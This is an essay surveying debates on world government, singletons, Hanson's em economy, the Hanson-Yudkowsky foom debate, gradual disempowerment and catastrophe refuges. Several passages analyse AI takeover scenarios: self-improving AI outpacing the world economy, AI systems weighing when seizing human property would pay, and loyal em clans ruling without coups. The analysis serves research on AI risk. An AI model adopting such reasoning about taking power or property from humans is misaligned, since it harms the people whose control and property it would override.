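Caplan has said different things about w. In the chapter he suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. In the 2018 interview he said that a totalitarian world might last 1,000 or 10,000 years, and that this was "not bad" compared with permanent extinction, though still a pretty bad outcome. The two remarks are compatible, because humanity could recover from a tyranny that ended. But his 25 per cent covers both regimes that last 1,000 years and regimes that last forever, and a single weight can't suit both. Someone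 who cares about the very distant future might give a 1,000-year tyranny a weight close to zero.

Caplan seems to give that future little weight. In his Econlib post, he said nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and he valued preventing other risks by counting the lives of people now living. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million lifetime risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion. A reader objected that extinction would also prevent a future that might last billions of years. Caplan's method would give equally little weight to his own subject, world tyranny, if it arose several centuries from now, since most of its victims have not been born yet. He did say he had never lost a night's sleep over the risk of such a tyranny.

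Caplan also doubts that d would be large. He told Wiblin that he couldn't think of a case in which the United Nations did much to reduce tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, although he granted that the World Trade Organization had probably helped trade. The American Spectator's *Risky Business*, a review of the 2008 book, likewise asked how the UN or even the European Union had managed the most minor crises. Wiblin thought that international institutions, arms control and norms against conquest had made war between the great powers less likely. None of this is strong evidence about a world government, which could enforce its decisions in a way the UN cannot. Caplan's account of totalitarian states suggests that a world government might lose the benefit if it became tyrannical. He thinks such states are worse at foreseeing disasters, though sometimes very good at dealing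 with one they take seriously. Stalin, for example, got nuclear weapons very quickly by giving them priority over everything else.

### Hughes on libertarian bias

Some people who studied catastrophic risks thought their colleagues worried too much about government. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, the sociologist James Hughes (2008) told an audience of these researchers that their community had a strong libertarian bias. Hughes had more or less favored world government since 1978, when he argued for it in a college application essay. He didn't mention Caplan, but he asked his listeners to stop indulging a "fear of hypothetical totalitarianism" while the world failed to stop mass killing in Darfur or to pay for basic sanitation.

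Hughes thought people notice the harm governments do because it is visible, and overlook the harm from having too little government. He claimed that Somalia's lack of a government affected the average person there more than Stalin's worst excesses affected the average Soviet citizen. That is hard to believe of the peasants who lived through Stalin's famines. It is also the wrong comparison for this dispute, because a world without a world government still has nearly 200 national ones. Caplan would like to abolish those too, but the argument in his chapter doesn't depend on abolishing them.

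Hughes was more persuasive about enforcement. He thought the contents of the UN's existing framework for disaster preparedness were exactly right, but the framework had little money and no way to make governments comply. After China tried to hide a SARS outbreak, the World Health Organization told countries to report outbreaks within 24 hours, but it couldn't enforce that either. Hughes wanted a standing UN army, international police to pursue people who broke biological weapons treaties, and worldwide tracking of the machines that make DNA. He pointed to the European Union and NATO as proof that countries can successfully pool some of their power.

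Hughes and Caplan agree that a totalitarian world government is not an immediate threat, but disagree about whether measures that look sensible now would lead towards one. Hughes's list includes an army, a police force and a surveillance system, all of which a world state would need. But each would start with a narrow task, and national governments would still have far larger forces. Caplan does not estimate how likely such bodies are to grow into a world government, and his 25 per cent figure applies only if they do.

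Hughes also conceded that a representative world body would have to seat some extremely odious regimes, because between a quarter and a half of the world's people lived under some form of authoritarian rule. He hoped to make those countries democratic first, without using force. Waiting for this would make a world government safer, but it might then come too late for a danger expected within a few decades.

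### Somin on exit and ignorant voters

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason, took Caplan's side in two blog posts in December 2008. In *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he argued that a few major powers can deal with most global problems by themselves. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases. Each is so large that a joint effort would fail if it cheated, so none of them can expect to free-ride on the others. If they fail to act because they honestly disagree about the costs, a democratic world government would contain the same disagreement.

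The argument suits problems that a few large countries cause, but it applies less well to Hughes's example of a biological weapon made in a small room, which could be in any country. An agreement among five powers would help only if they could make everyone else comply, and they would then be doing part of a world government's job.

In his other post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin listed three dangers of a world government, from the most likely to the most serious: it would stifle diversity and competition between governments, it would leave people with nowhere to emigrate, and it might become totalitarian. He has returned to the subject several times since. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, Somin (2017) explains why he values emigration, or "foot voting", more than elections. He argues that most voters have little reason to learn about politics because a single vote hardly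 ever matters, while people choosing where to live have good reason to learn about their options because their own choice decides the outcome.

Voters would have a much harder task in a world election, since Americans and Chinese would have to judge policies for each other's countries. Somin's complaint about voters differs a little from Caplan's. Somin thinks they don't bother to learn, whereas Caplan thinks they hold on to mistaken beliefs. Better information would therefore do more to fix the problem Somin describes.

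Somin supports open borders, and he admits that a world government might remove the barriers that now keep most people from moving. Many people could then choose among more places to live than they can today. He doesn't count on this happening, because many governments restrict movement even inside their own territory. He also doubts that a federal constitution would protect the provinces' freedom to differ, because the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises.

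To show how a small risk builds up, Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any year. He puts the chance of dictatorship within a century at 37 per cent, but that is the chance that the democracy survives (0.99^100 is about 0.37), and the chance of dictatorship is about 63 per cent. The mistake, which he repeats in a later essay for the Cato Institute, makes his case look weaker than it is. Over Caplan's 1,000 years, an annual risk of only 0.1 per cent would also give about a 63 per cent chance of dictatorship.

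The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but Somin gives a reason to doubt this. No totalitarian movement has ever taken power in an advanced, long-established democracy, so a world democracy might become safer as it aged. But it would first have to survive its early years, when most of its people would have little or no experience of democracy. Somin thinks the average country is politically closer to Russia in 1917 or Germany in 1933 than to the modern United States.

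Somin guesses that the chance of a world government becoming totalitarian within a century or two of its founding is far less than 50 per cent. He thinks even a small chance should give people pause. Advocates of world government ask the public to take precautions against unlikely environmental disasters, he says, and the same principle should apply to political ones. But that principle gives a reason against both uniting and staying divided, so choosing between them requires comparing the risks, as in the break-even table.

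The Cato essay adds a danger that Caplan doesn't discuss. Governments have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 largely because they fear retaliation. A world government with a monopoly on such weapons would have no retaliation to fear, and might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others. But the monopoly would also end the danger of nuclear war between states, so it is an argument both for and against a world government.

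### The number of countries since 2008

Caplan thought that Europe had moved perhaps halfway to a regional government, that it might be as unified as the United States within a century, and that other regions would copy it. Eighteen years is a short test, but the European Union has as many members now as when he wrote. Croatia joined in 2013 and the United Kingdom left in 2020, which brought the number back to 27. Montenegro applied in 2008, and Geographical's *The new nations that have been formed in recent decades* blames its failure to get in partly on existing members' reluctance to expand. Somin counted the British vote to leave and the rise of nationalist parties among the reasons world government had become less likely, but added that the trend may not last because younger and better-educated voters are less nationalistic.

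The Union has still gained powers. The European Central Bank has supervised the largest banks in the euro area since 2014, and in 2020 the members agreed to borrow jointly to pay for recovery from the pandemic. No other region has come close to this degree of union. Britain's departure also bears on Caplan's fear, because a union that members can leave does not remove the freer neighbour with which people can compare their own government.

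The number of countries has hardly changed. South Sudan, which joined the United Nations in July 2011, is the only new member since 2006 on the UN's list (United Nations 2022), and it raised the total from 192 to 193. No member has disappeared since Caplan wrote. The list's notes record a few earlier mergers that lasted, such as those of the two Germanys and the two Yemens in 1990, and one between Egypt and Syria that broke up after three years. Secession has also slowed. According to Axios' *Why the world map froze* (2020), the UN gained 44 members in the 1960s and 26 in the early 1990s, but only South Sudan in the 2010s. PolGeoNow (2011), in a count updated in January 2026, lists seven would-be states with partial recognition, including Somaliland, which Israel recognized in December 2025.

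So far the world is on the path to which Caplan gave a risk of 0.1 per cent, but only 18 of the 1,000 years his estimate covers have passed. The number of countries is also a crude measure of what he fears, because governments can hand over one power after another to a world agency and still keep their seats at the UN. Somin thinks such an arrangement could become a world state in all but name, and that it might be more dangerous than an openly declared one because voters would be slower to notice.

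## Hanson's economy of competing brain emulations, 1994 to 2016

Caplan and Somin want the world to keep many independent governments, but they say little about what centuries of competition would do to the people living under them. Hanson has described a competitive future in much more detail. This hasn't always helped the case against singletons, because most workers in that future earn only enough to keep running. Bostrom used the same kind of reasoning to argue that humanity may need a singleton.

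### Copying a lawyer

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposes that people will learn to copy a human brain into a computer before they learn to write software as intelligent as a person. Engineers would take a brain apart, record the state of each small unit and its connections, and run a model of all the units together. Hanson thought they could do this without a theory of how thinking works, just as a programmer can move an old program to a new kind of machine without understanding it. He called the resulting model an upload, and later an emulation, or em. It would think and work as the person whose brain was copied would.

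In Hanson's example, an investor offers a loan to an em (a brain emulation) who works as a contract lawyer, so that she can pay for a copy of herself. The copy needs no childhood or law school, starts with no possessions, and repays the loan out of her wages. If the lawyer thinks her copy would still find life worth living, she may well agree, more than once. Most lawyers might refuse, but that would not keep wages up, because copies of the one who accepted could fill the whole profession.

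As an invented example, suppose that a country has 1 million lawyers earning $100,000 a year, and that an em lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run, including loan repayments. Suppose also that clients buy four times as much legal work whenever its price halves. While lawyers earn more than $10,000, each new copy brings in more than it costs, so the copying continues. It stops when the wage reaches $10,000, at which point there is work for 100 million lawyers. If cheaper computers cut the cost of running an em to $5,000, the wage also falls to $5,000, and the number of lawyers rises to 400 million.

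At the $10,000 wage, clients spend $1 trillion on lawyers instead of $100 billion, and nearly all of it goes to suppliers of computers, electricity and loans. Total wealth could therefore rise while wages fell. Someone who owned a share of everything could stop working and still get richer, but a human lawyer with only her labour to sell would lose 90 per cent of her income. Hanson advised readers to spread their savings over many kinds of asset and look for ways to sell part of their future wages in advance.

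Hanson expected voters to demand a ban on brain emulations, or "ems". He argued that without a world government or strong treaties, a ban would only delay ems until some country allowed them, and that even a world government might miss copying hidden with cryptography. He also thought delay would do harm, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The earliest ems would then be faster and cheaper to copy, and copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. If politicians had to act, he preferred a tax on copies, with the proceeds going to people who had lost out. He noted in a footnote that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

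Copying would also change which values are common. Among ordinary humans, values that lead to large families spread slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. If one person in 1,000 were a Hutterite, every child stayed in the faith and everyone else only replaced themselves, the Hutterites would need five generations to become a majority. Ems could multiply as fast as factories could build computers for them, and each copy would start with exactly the values of the original. The ems who spread would be capable, willing to work for very little, and likely to value life even when it was hard. Lenders would speed this up by seeking them out.

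### The race to colonize space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied the same idea to space. He asked whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our region long ago and still left most of the sky looking unused. In his model, ships called "seeds" fly to "oases", such as stars, and found colonies that launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against ships moving at a large fraction of light speed.

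A colony has resources R(s) after growing for a time s. It uses a fixed amount F to build a launching facility and an amount C for each seed, so it can launch N = (R(s) − F)/C seeds. If one seed in A survives the journey, a colony founds G = N/A new colonies on average. Each generation advances a distance x in a time T, including the stay at the oasis and the flight. The colonists at the front are those with the highest speed x/T that still keeps G at 1 or more. If G were above 1 there, some colonists could launch a little earlier and pull ahead, so G falls to exactly 1.

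Suppose one seed in 1,000 survives, and a colony at the frontier must spend everything it has to build 1,000 seeds. Colonies that set aside a tenth of their resources for art or comfort each launch 900 seeds and found an average of 0.9 new colonies. After 50 generations, their number has fallen to 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of what it was. If they waited until they had built the other 100 seeds, other colonies would take the frontier first. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

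The model assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine who leads. Hanson left property rights and other kinds of coordination to later research. In a March 1998 email, Hanson (1998) told the programmer Wei Dai that effective property rights would slow the colonists down. The resources needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. To prevent the race, an authority would therefore have to exist before it began, which is one of the stronger arguments for forming a singleton early.

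Later writers doubted that the race would be so destructive. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, considers colonists who travel very long distances in one jump. They go through few generations, so selection has few chances to change them. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) describes a contest between "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with happy people, and "Locusts", who want only to spread. The Eudaimonians need not fall far behind, because they can settle new systems at nearly full speed and put off living well until the frontier has passed. This works only if they still want to live well by then, and Hanson's model allows values to change along the way.

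### Bostrom's case for controlling evolution

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that competition of this kind could destroy everything people value. Evolution favours whatever reproduces most successfully, and he saw no reason to expect that to be good. He suggested that uploads might save money by handing over more and more of their thinking to specialized software, until nothing conscious remained to enjoy the growing economy. Or they might stay conscious but give up unprofitable activities. Humans may enjoy jokes, music and dancing partly because these show off health and intelligence to mates and allies. If employers could test an upload's abilities directly, such displays would lose their use, and uploads who dropped them could work for less.

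The loss could be slow if the pleasures were cheap. Suppose people who reinvest everything earn 10 per cent a year, while people who spend a twentieth of their returns on pleasure grow their wealth by 9.5 per cent. If the spenders begin with 99 per cent of the world's wealth, the reinvestors need about 1,000 years to catch up. If investments double every month, they need about 15 years.

A single country could tax away the reinvestors' advantage, but they might move abroad, or a country without the tax might grow faster. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions only a singleton could stop the process, by changing the incentives so that valuable ways of life were rewarded too. The singleton would have to keep its subjects from escaping the policy and its own officials from gradually abandoning it.

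Hanson had given part of an answer in 1994. He argued that people's taste for comfort, leisure, adventure and friendship evolved because it helped their ancestors survive and multiply. He expected ems to lose only the "frills" that didn't make them more productive. People who rest and get on with their colleagues often work better, so ems would probably keep some of what we value. But this is a guess about which pleasures are productive, and Bostrom was worried about losing the ones that aren't.

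### Could one project outrun the world economy?

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias* about how advanced AI would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. If that can happen, a singleton could appear without anyone deciding to create a world government, and what happened next would depend on the goals of the AI or its owners.

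Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make further improvements to the same tools, and keep the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

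Yudkowsky thought this left out what was new about AI. Engelbart's tools helped people think but didn't change the human brain, which still did the inventing. An AI that understood its own code could improve the part of itself that made the improvements, and each gain would help it find the next. He admitted that a weak AI could no more do this than a chimpanzee could redesign its own brain. But he saw no reason why an AI past a certain level of ability should be limited to the growth rates of human economies or need to cooperate with anyone.

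Hanson argued that if changes in how invention works mattered most, growth should have accelerated when they arrived, and he didn't think it had. The three great accelerations he recognized came with humans, farming and industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He added that the ability to change one's own design doesn't give someone the wisdom to change it well. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his theory, and that farming hadn't crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations.

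Their disagreement is largely about how fast a leading project would grow and how soon rivals would learn its methods. If a project producing $100 million a year began to double its output every month, it would need about 19 months to match the rest of a world economy of about $60 trillion. If rivals learned its methods after three months, it would have reached only $800 million a year, and the rivals would then grow just as fast. But if it doubled every day, it would match the rest of the world in under three weeks, long before rivals learned its methods.

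Hanson argued that a winner's lead stays small when competitors copy one another, share technical standards, buy from one another and own parts of one another. He thought information leaked much more freely when farming and industry began than when life began, so the winners took less. If AI followed the same pattern, many firms and their investors and suppliers would share the gains. Yudkowsky agreed that these conditions limit a lead, but expected self-improvement to outweigh them. He also objected to Hanson's assumption that a dominant AI would be bad, arguing that a mind more powerful than all others could leave people alone if its makers had given it the right goals.

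In his post "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that talk of winning everything could do harm, because a group that expects its rivals to take everything has little reason to trade with them. A 2013 Econlib post agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one ever came, would arrive gradually and in many places, but its author was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible at all.

AI companies have since copied one another's methods quickly, often within months, which fits Hanson's account. But human researchers did most of the work on those methods, and Yudkowsky was talking about an AI that does the research itself.

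### Life in *The Age of Em*

Hanson returned to ems in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book forecasting their economy. He expected ems to arrive in perhaps a century, and thought their age would last only a year or two by human clocks before something stranger replaced it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes Caplan's usual reaction to Hanson's research as "No way! Impossible!", followed by years of thinking about it.

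Hanson expected copies of fewer than 1,000 people to make up the great majority of ems, because employers could copy the best workers in the world. All the copies of one person would form a clan, whose members would have good reason to trust one another because they would know how the others think. A clan could lend its members money, insure them and bargain with employers for them, and its reputation would suffer if one of them cheated. A busy em might also make a copy for a single task, which would work for a few hours and then end, or retire to a slower and cheaper computer. Hanson thought ems would come to see ending this way much as people see forgetting what happened at a party.

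A typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human, so a year or two could feel like an age. Hanson expected the em economy to double about every month, based partly on past accelerations. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era, so doubling became 250 times faster and then about 67 times faster. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two past jumps are very little evidence for a third, but Hanson also argued more directly that factories can build computers much faster than people can raise and train children, so an economy that manufactures its workers does not have to wait for them to grow up.

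To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, a month would feel like 83 years, so an economy that doubled every month would seem to grow by less than 1 per cent a year. Distance would matter more because delays in communication would feel longer. A signal takes about 0.2 milliseconds to travel 20 kilometres and back through optical fibre, which would feel like a fifth of a second. A reply from across the Atlantic would seem to take about a minute. Hanson therefore expected ems to crowd into a few enormous cities, heated by the computers that ran them, while most humans lived elsewhere, supported by their investments.

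Companies could copy whole teams whose members worked well together. Managers might run faster than their subordinates so that they could supervise more of them. In city government, giving each em one vote would fail, because a rich clan could win an election by making more copies of itself. Hanson suggested weighting votes by speed, since a faster em uses more computing power and experiences more time. He also thought cities might auction space, power and cooling in combinations, and that cities and firms might use betting markets to choose policies or managers. Elsewhere he has proposed that people choose among competing private laws, and ems might do so too.

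These arrangements could make exit easier for ems than it is for people today. An em could leave a badly run city by sending a copy of its mind over a cable, provided that another city had room and its own city let the signal out. But whoever controls the computer controls the em inside it. In 1994 Hanson had warned that pirates might steal one copy of an em and torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves. He thought ems would be somewhat paranoid about security, and might prefer bodies with skulls that self-destruct when someone breaks in. A government that seized a city's computers would have the same power as the pirates, but over every em in the city.

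### What Hanson predicts and what he favours

Hanson offers *The Age of Em* as a forecast of what would happen if nobody tried hard to prevent it. He thinks people should find out where the world is heading before they try to redirect it. In 1994 he called the scenario exciting, mainly because it was easier to see clearly than most of the future. But he did recommend then that people accept ems, speed up the technology, and let ems live and trade among humans under the same institutions.

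His advice depends partly on how he counts ems' interests. In the earlier example, 100 million lawyers on $10,000 replace 1 million on $100,000. This is a disaster for the average standard of living, but it may be a large gain if we add up all the lives, provided each one is worth living. Hanson leans towards adding them up. He argues that a highly copied em prefers having many poorer copies to being one rich person, just as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. An em can at least consent to copying in advance, but that does little to help a copy who turns out to hate her life and cannot pay for a different one.

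Hanson does not think competition is bound to decide everything. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that our descendants' character will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they have mostly competed. Bostrom and Hanson therefore agree that a world authority could prevent this kind of future, but they disagree about whether preventing it would be worth the risks of such an authority.

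### Whether competition would destroy what people value

Alexander put Bostrom's fear in its best-known form in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay named after a god to whom people sacrificed their children. In his example, which has the same structure as an arms race, a thousand fish farms pollute the lake they share. A filter costs one farm $300 a month and saves every farm $1 a month. If all the farms ran filters, each would be $700 a month better off, but each can gain more by switching its own off, so they all end up without filters. Alexander thinks this happens wherever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, and that only spare resources, physical limits or coordination have held it back. Technology is removing the limits, so he hoped for a benevolent superintelligence powerful enough to end the competition.

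The fish farmers could also solve their problem with a contract, a local regulation or a single owner for the lake, and the libertarian economists would recommend any of these over a ruler of the world. Equivalents are hard to find when the competitors are states, or colonists spread across the galaxy.

Guive Assadi, a researcher on AI governance, has tried to work out when competition would lead to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. One of his examples is the spread of agriculture. Early farmers often ate worse than foragers, but they took over the land because there were many more of them. He argues that either a world government or a lasting advantage for defenders over attackers could prevent a similar outcome. If a small country can defend its territory at little cost, its people can spend their wealth on things they enjoy without losing their country to a neighbour that spends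 everything on growth. A lasting defensive advantage would therefore give opponents of a singleton an alternative, but nobody knows whether future weapons will favour defence.

Slate Star Codex's review of *The Age of Em* imagined where Hanson's economy might lead. Today a battery company's workers support families, and a parent buys the car that uses the battery. Suppose that robots replace the workers, software replaces the managers and investors, and the customers are other companies of the same kind. The economy could keep growing even though nobody wanted anything it made. Hanson's forecast excludes this case as long as ems remain human, because they are still people with their own wants. He expects them to remain human because the brain is too complicated to redesign. But in 1994 he conceded that once people learned to modify minds heavily, the age of uploads would be over and he could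 no longer predict much. His answer therefore covers only the year or two he expects that age to last, and Bostrom was worried about what comes afterwards.

### Whether humans would keep their property

In a chapter on multipolar outcomes in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 but only about 2 million by the early 1950s, because engines had made most of them worth less than the cost of their feed. Unlike horses, humans own capital. Bostrom agreed that humans could become enormously rich if they kept it, but he doubted that everyone would have some to begin with or that they could keep it for long.

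One point in Hanson's favour is that humans could become far richer even as their share of the em economy shrank. Suppose they own all of it at the start, it doubles every 30 days, and they spend enough that their own wealth doubles only every 35 days. After two years their share would have fallen to about 9 per cent, but they would be nearly 2 million times as rich. Hanson predicted that humans who avoided copying would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". Their comfort would depend on whoever owned the other 91 per cent continuing to respect their property.

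Hanson expected brain emulations ("ems") to respect human property because they would use the same courts and banks to deal with one another. In 1994 he compared this to why short people don't kill all the tall people and take their belongings. The short people would have to wonder who would be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Because violence is more common between groups that live apart, he warned against banishing ems to space or treating them as slaves. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he compared humans to retired people, whom workers could rob but don't. Ems would have their own retirees, who would also need the law to protect them.

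But humans would be 1,000 times slower than ems and would all live outside the cities where ems make the laws, so the two groups would differ far more than tall and short people do. Many peoples have lost their land to stronger newcomers despite treaties. Workers also have other reasons to spare retirees. Retirees vote, they are often the workers' parents, and most workers hope to retire. Slow, retired ems might count on some of that goodwill, but it is less clear that humans could after ems had lived through many subjective centuries.

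Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues raised a similar worry about AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people to work, buy, pay taxes and fight. If AI could do those things, the pressure to serve people would weaken, even if no AI rebelled. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, as some oil-rich governments have little reason to listen to theirs. Such a government could change the laws that protect property, so owning shares would not be enough to keep humans safe.

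Many competing governments might not help here. Each would have reason to rely on AI if the others did, and a country that kept people in jobs to protect them would fall behind. Being able to move to another country doesn't help people whom no country needs. But a world government that ran on AI would depend on its citizens just as little, and they would have nowhere else to go.

### Ems, AI and the return of the singleton

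Hanson's forecast assumes that ems arrive before AI of human ability. So far AI is well ahead. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Hanson also took seriously the possibility that AI would come first. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI, budgeted about $230,000 between 2016 and 2019 to cover salaries and related costs for Hanson and his staff on a project about futures in which AI grows out of ordinary software.

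Hanson's argument about wages applies to any worker that a company can copy cheaply, whether or not it is a brain emulation. Such workers will drive wages down towards the cost of running the copies. But much of his case for peace between ems and humans depends on the human feelings and habits that ems would bring with them. AI built from ordinary software might lack both, and its goals wouldn't necessarily include anything that humans would recognize as a good life.

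A world of ems might not stay competitive. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took up a suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman that copies of one em could form a "superorganism" whose members would willingly die for the group's shared goals. Such a group could run an army or a police force without fearing a coup, and could grow very large without its members pursuing their own interests. It might conquer its rivals or agree with them to merge. Hanson had expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He thought an em with a million copies would try harder to be different from the rest. But if even a few families stayed loyal, competition might favour them. A dictator from one of these families could also save a copy of himself when his conviction was strongest and name it as his successor, which would remove the weakness that Caplan found in totalitarian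 states.

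## Refuges, private law and liability instead of central control, 2008 to 2023

Anyone who rejects a world authority still has to say what should protect people from catastrophe. Since 2008 Hanson has proposed underground refuges, compulsory crime insurance and special damages against AI companies whose systems get out of control. Most of these proposals need governments to pass laws and run courts, but he does not ask for a world government.

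### How disasters vary in size

Hanson (2008), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, a chapter in the same book as Caplan's, argues that a very large disaster may kill most of its victims indirectly, through the collapse of their society. A rich society needs a steady supply of things such as electricity, water and food, and a long failure of one can cause the others to fail. People also cooperate partly to protect their reputations, which matter less when they may not live long. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one to save his life. Thieves then expect to go free, and other people stop making anything that thieves could take.

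For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event more severe than s roughly follows a power law, P(S > s) = ks^(−a), where k is a constant and a is the "power" of that kind of disaster. A high power means large events are very rare compared with small ones. The table uses the powers Hanson collected for deaths, and its last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Kind of disaster | Power | How much rarer a tenfold deadlier event is | Expected deaths in each tenfold size range, relative to the range below |
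|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes, terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 25 times | 0.4 |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 3.8 times | 2.6 |
| Wars, earthquakes | 0.41 | 2.6 times | 3.9 |
| Measles, whooping cough | 0.26 | 1.8 times | 5.5 |

If these power laws hold for very large wars and plagues, most of the expected deaths come from the few that would kill a large part of humanity. Hanson therefore thinks governments should spend the most on those, although voters may reward them for preparing for common emergencies. He admits that researchers dispute how far power laws extend. He also says that letting countries have nuclear weapons can discourage small wars but encourage large ones, which is a problem for anyone who relies on independent states to keep the peace.

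Estimates of the chance of extinction depend heavily on a guess about how much people differ in their ability to survive. If a disaster's strength alone decides how many people die, Hanson's figures for war imply about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills everyone. He prefers to assume that some people are much harder to kill than others because they are healthier, richer, better armed or farther away. His formula is 1/D = 1/T + 1/S, where T is the world's population, S is the strength of the disaster and D is the number who die. A disaster with S equal to T kills half of humanity, and one 99 times as strong kills 99 per cent.

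On this assumption, the chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people alive is about 1 in 500,000 a year. Hanson treats 100 as the fewest survivors who could save humanity, if they were close together, because groups of about 70 people seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. He thinks the survivors' descendants could return to today's population and wealth within 20,000 years.

### Refuges and the price of a place

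If survival varies as Hanson assumes, a few extra survivors could allow humanity to recover rather than go extinct. Halving the number needed for recovery, from 100 to 50, would make extinction about a quarter less likely. Hanson also says that cutting the number from 1,000 to 10 would be like making disasters fifty times rarer, but his exponent of 0.41 gives a factor of only about 6.6. A refuge that reliably kept 100 people alive would be better still, since humanity would not have to depend on chance survivors.

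He imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, with years of supplies and ways to watch the surface and keep looters out. He thinks the residents should include hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a hundred people cannot run an industrial economy and their machines would soon break down. He suggests rotating the residents so that they keep their skills, and testing refuges by isolating people near them for long periods.

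At the 2008 conference in Oxford, Hanson proposed a market in refuge places. The journalist Ronald Bailey compared him to Dr. Strangelove. *Refuge Markets*, Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias, describes a refuge with forty hunter-gatherers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs, which opens every six months for supplies and new residents. The amateurs would hold tickets that they could buy and sell years in advance.

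Hanson concedes in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, another Overcoming Bias post, that ordinary markets cannot price extinction. The tickets are meant to get around this problem, because a place in a refuge keeps its value almost until extinction. To separate the danger from ordinary price changes, he would pair each refuge with an equally plain "resort", such as a cheap hotel above it, and compare the prices of the two tickets.

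Suppose a week at the resort costs $500 and being in the refuge when disaster strikes is worth $1 million to a buyer. If the chance of disaster that week is 1 in 1,000, a refuge ticket is worth $1,500, or three resort tickets. Traders could also buy tickets valid only if a government adopted a policy such as a geoengineering programme. If refuge tickets valid only with the programme cost as much as five resort tickets, and those valid only without it cost as much as three, traders would be estimating that the programme doubled the danger.

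A reader of Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* objected that the price of a refuge ticket reflects more than the chance of disaster. If survival were worth $2 million instead of $1 million, the same three-ticket price would imply a chance of 1 in 2,000. This problem matters less when traders compare two policies, unless a policy also changes how much survival is worth. Another reader expected the powerful to confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson answers that prices can still guide policy if refuges have a substantial chance of honouring the tickets and that chance doesn't depend much on the policy. But a ticket's price would not reflect the risk of a disaster that also killed everyone in the refuge, which is the kind that would certainly end humanity.

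### Why Hanson prefers shared law to shared values

Refuges would be little use against a hostile AI that searched for survivors. Yudkowsky wanted to give powerful AI the right goals. Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, that shared law mattered more. He had asked his students what kind of robots they wanted in future, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones with low status. Experts at a workshop on advanced AI would accept capable robots, but most thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

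Hanson compared the choice to moving abroad. People forced to leave their country would look for a place where they could earn a living and where thieves were under control, rather than compare citizens' answers to a survey about values. He thought people should likewise want robots that were productive and law-abiding. Once robots were far more capable than people, humans would be like retirees, a comparison he used again in *The Age of Em*.

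A reader replied that engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law could give them other good values too. Hanson's argument matters more if engineers can't reliably choose robots' values, but then something else has to make the robots obey. In 1994 he had advised that ems should live among humans under shared institutions, so that many alliances would include both ems and humans. He repeated this advice for robots in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a follow-up on Overcoming Bias.

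AI systems' self-interest could then protect humans. If humans owned 1 per cent of all wealth and AI systems owned the rest, seizing the human share would make each AI system about 1 per cent richer. They would lose on balance if breaking the rule added more than about 1 percentage point to the chance that a later coalition would rob them of everything. But if they could treat humans as a special case without making one another nervous, they would gain from the robbery. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, starts from the fear that a powerful AI would take people's property whenever it could use the property well enough to cover the cost of stealing it. The post describes an earlier doubt that law could protect people from much stronger minds, but now partly accepts Hanson's view.

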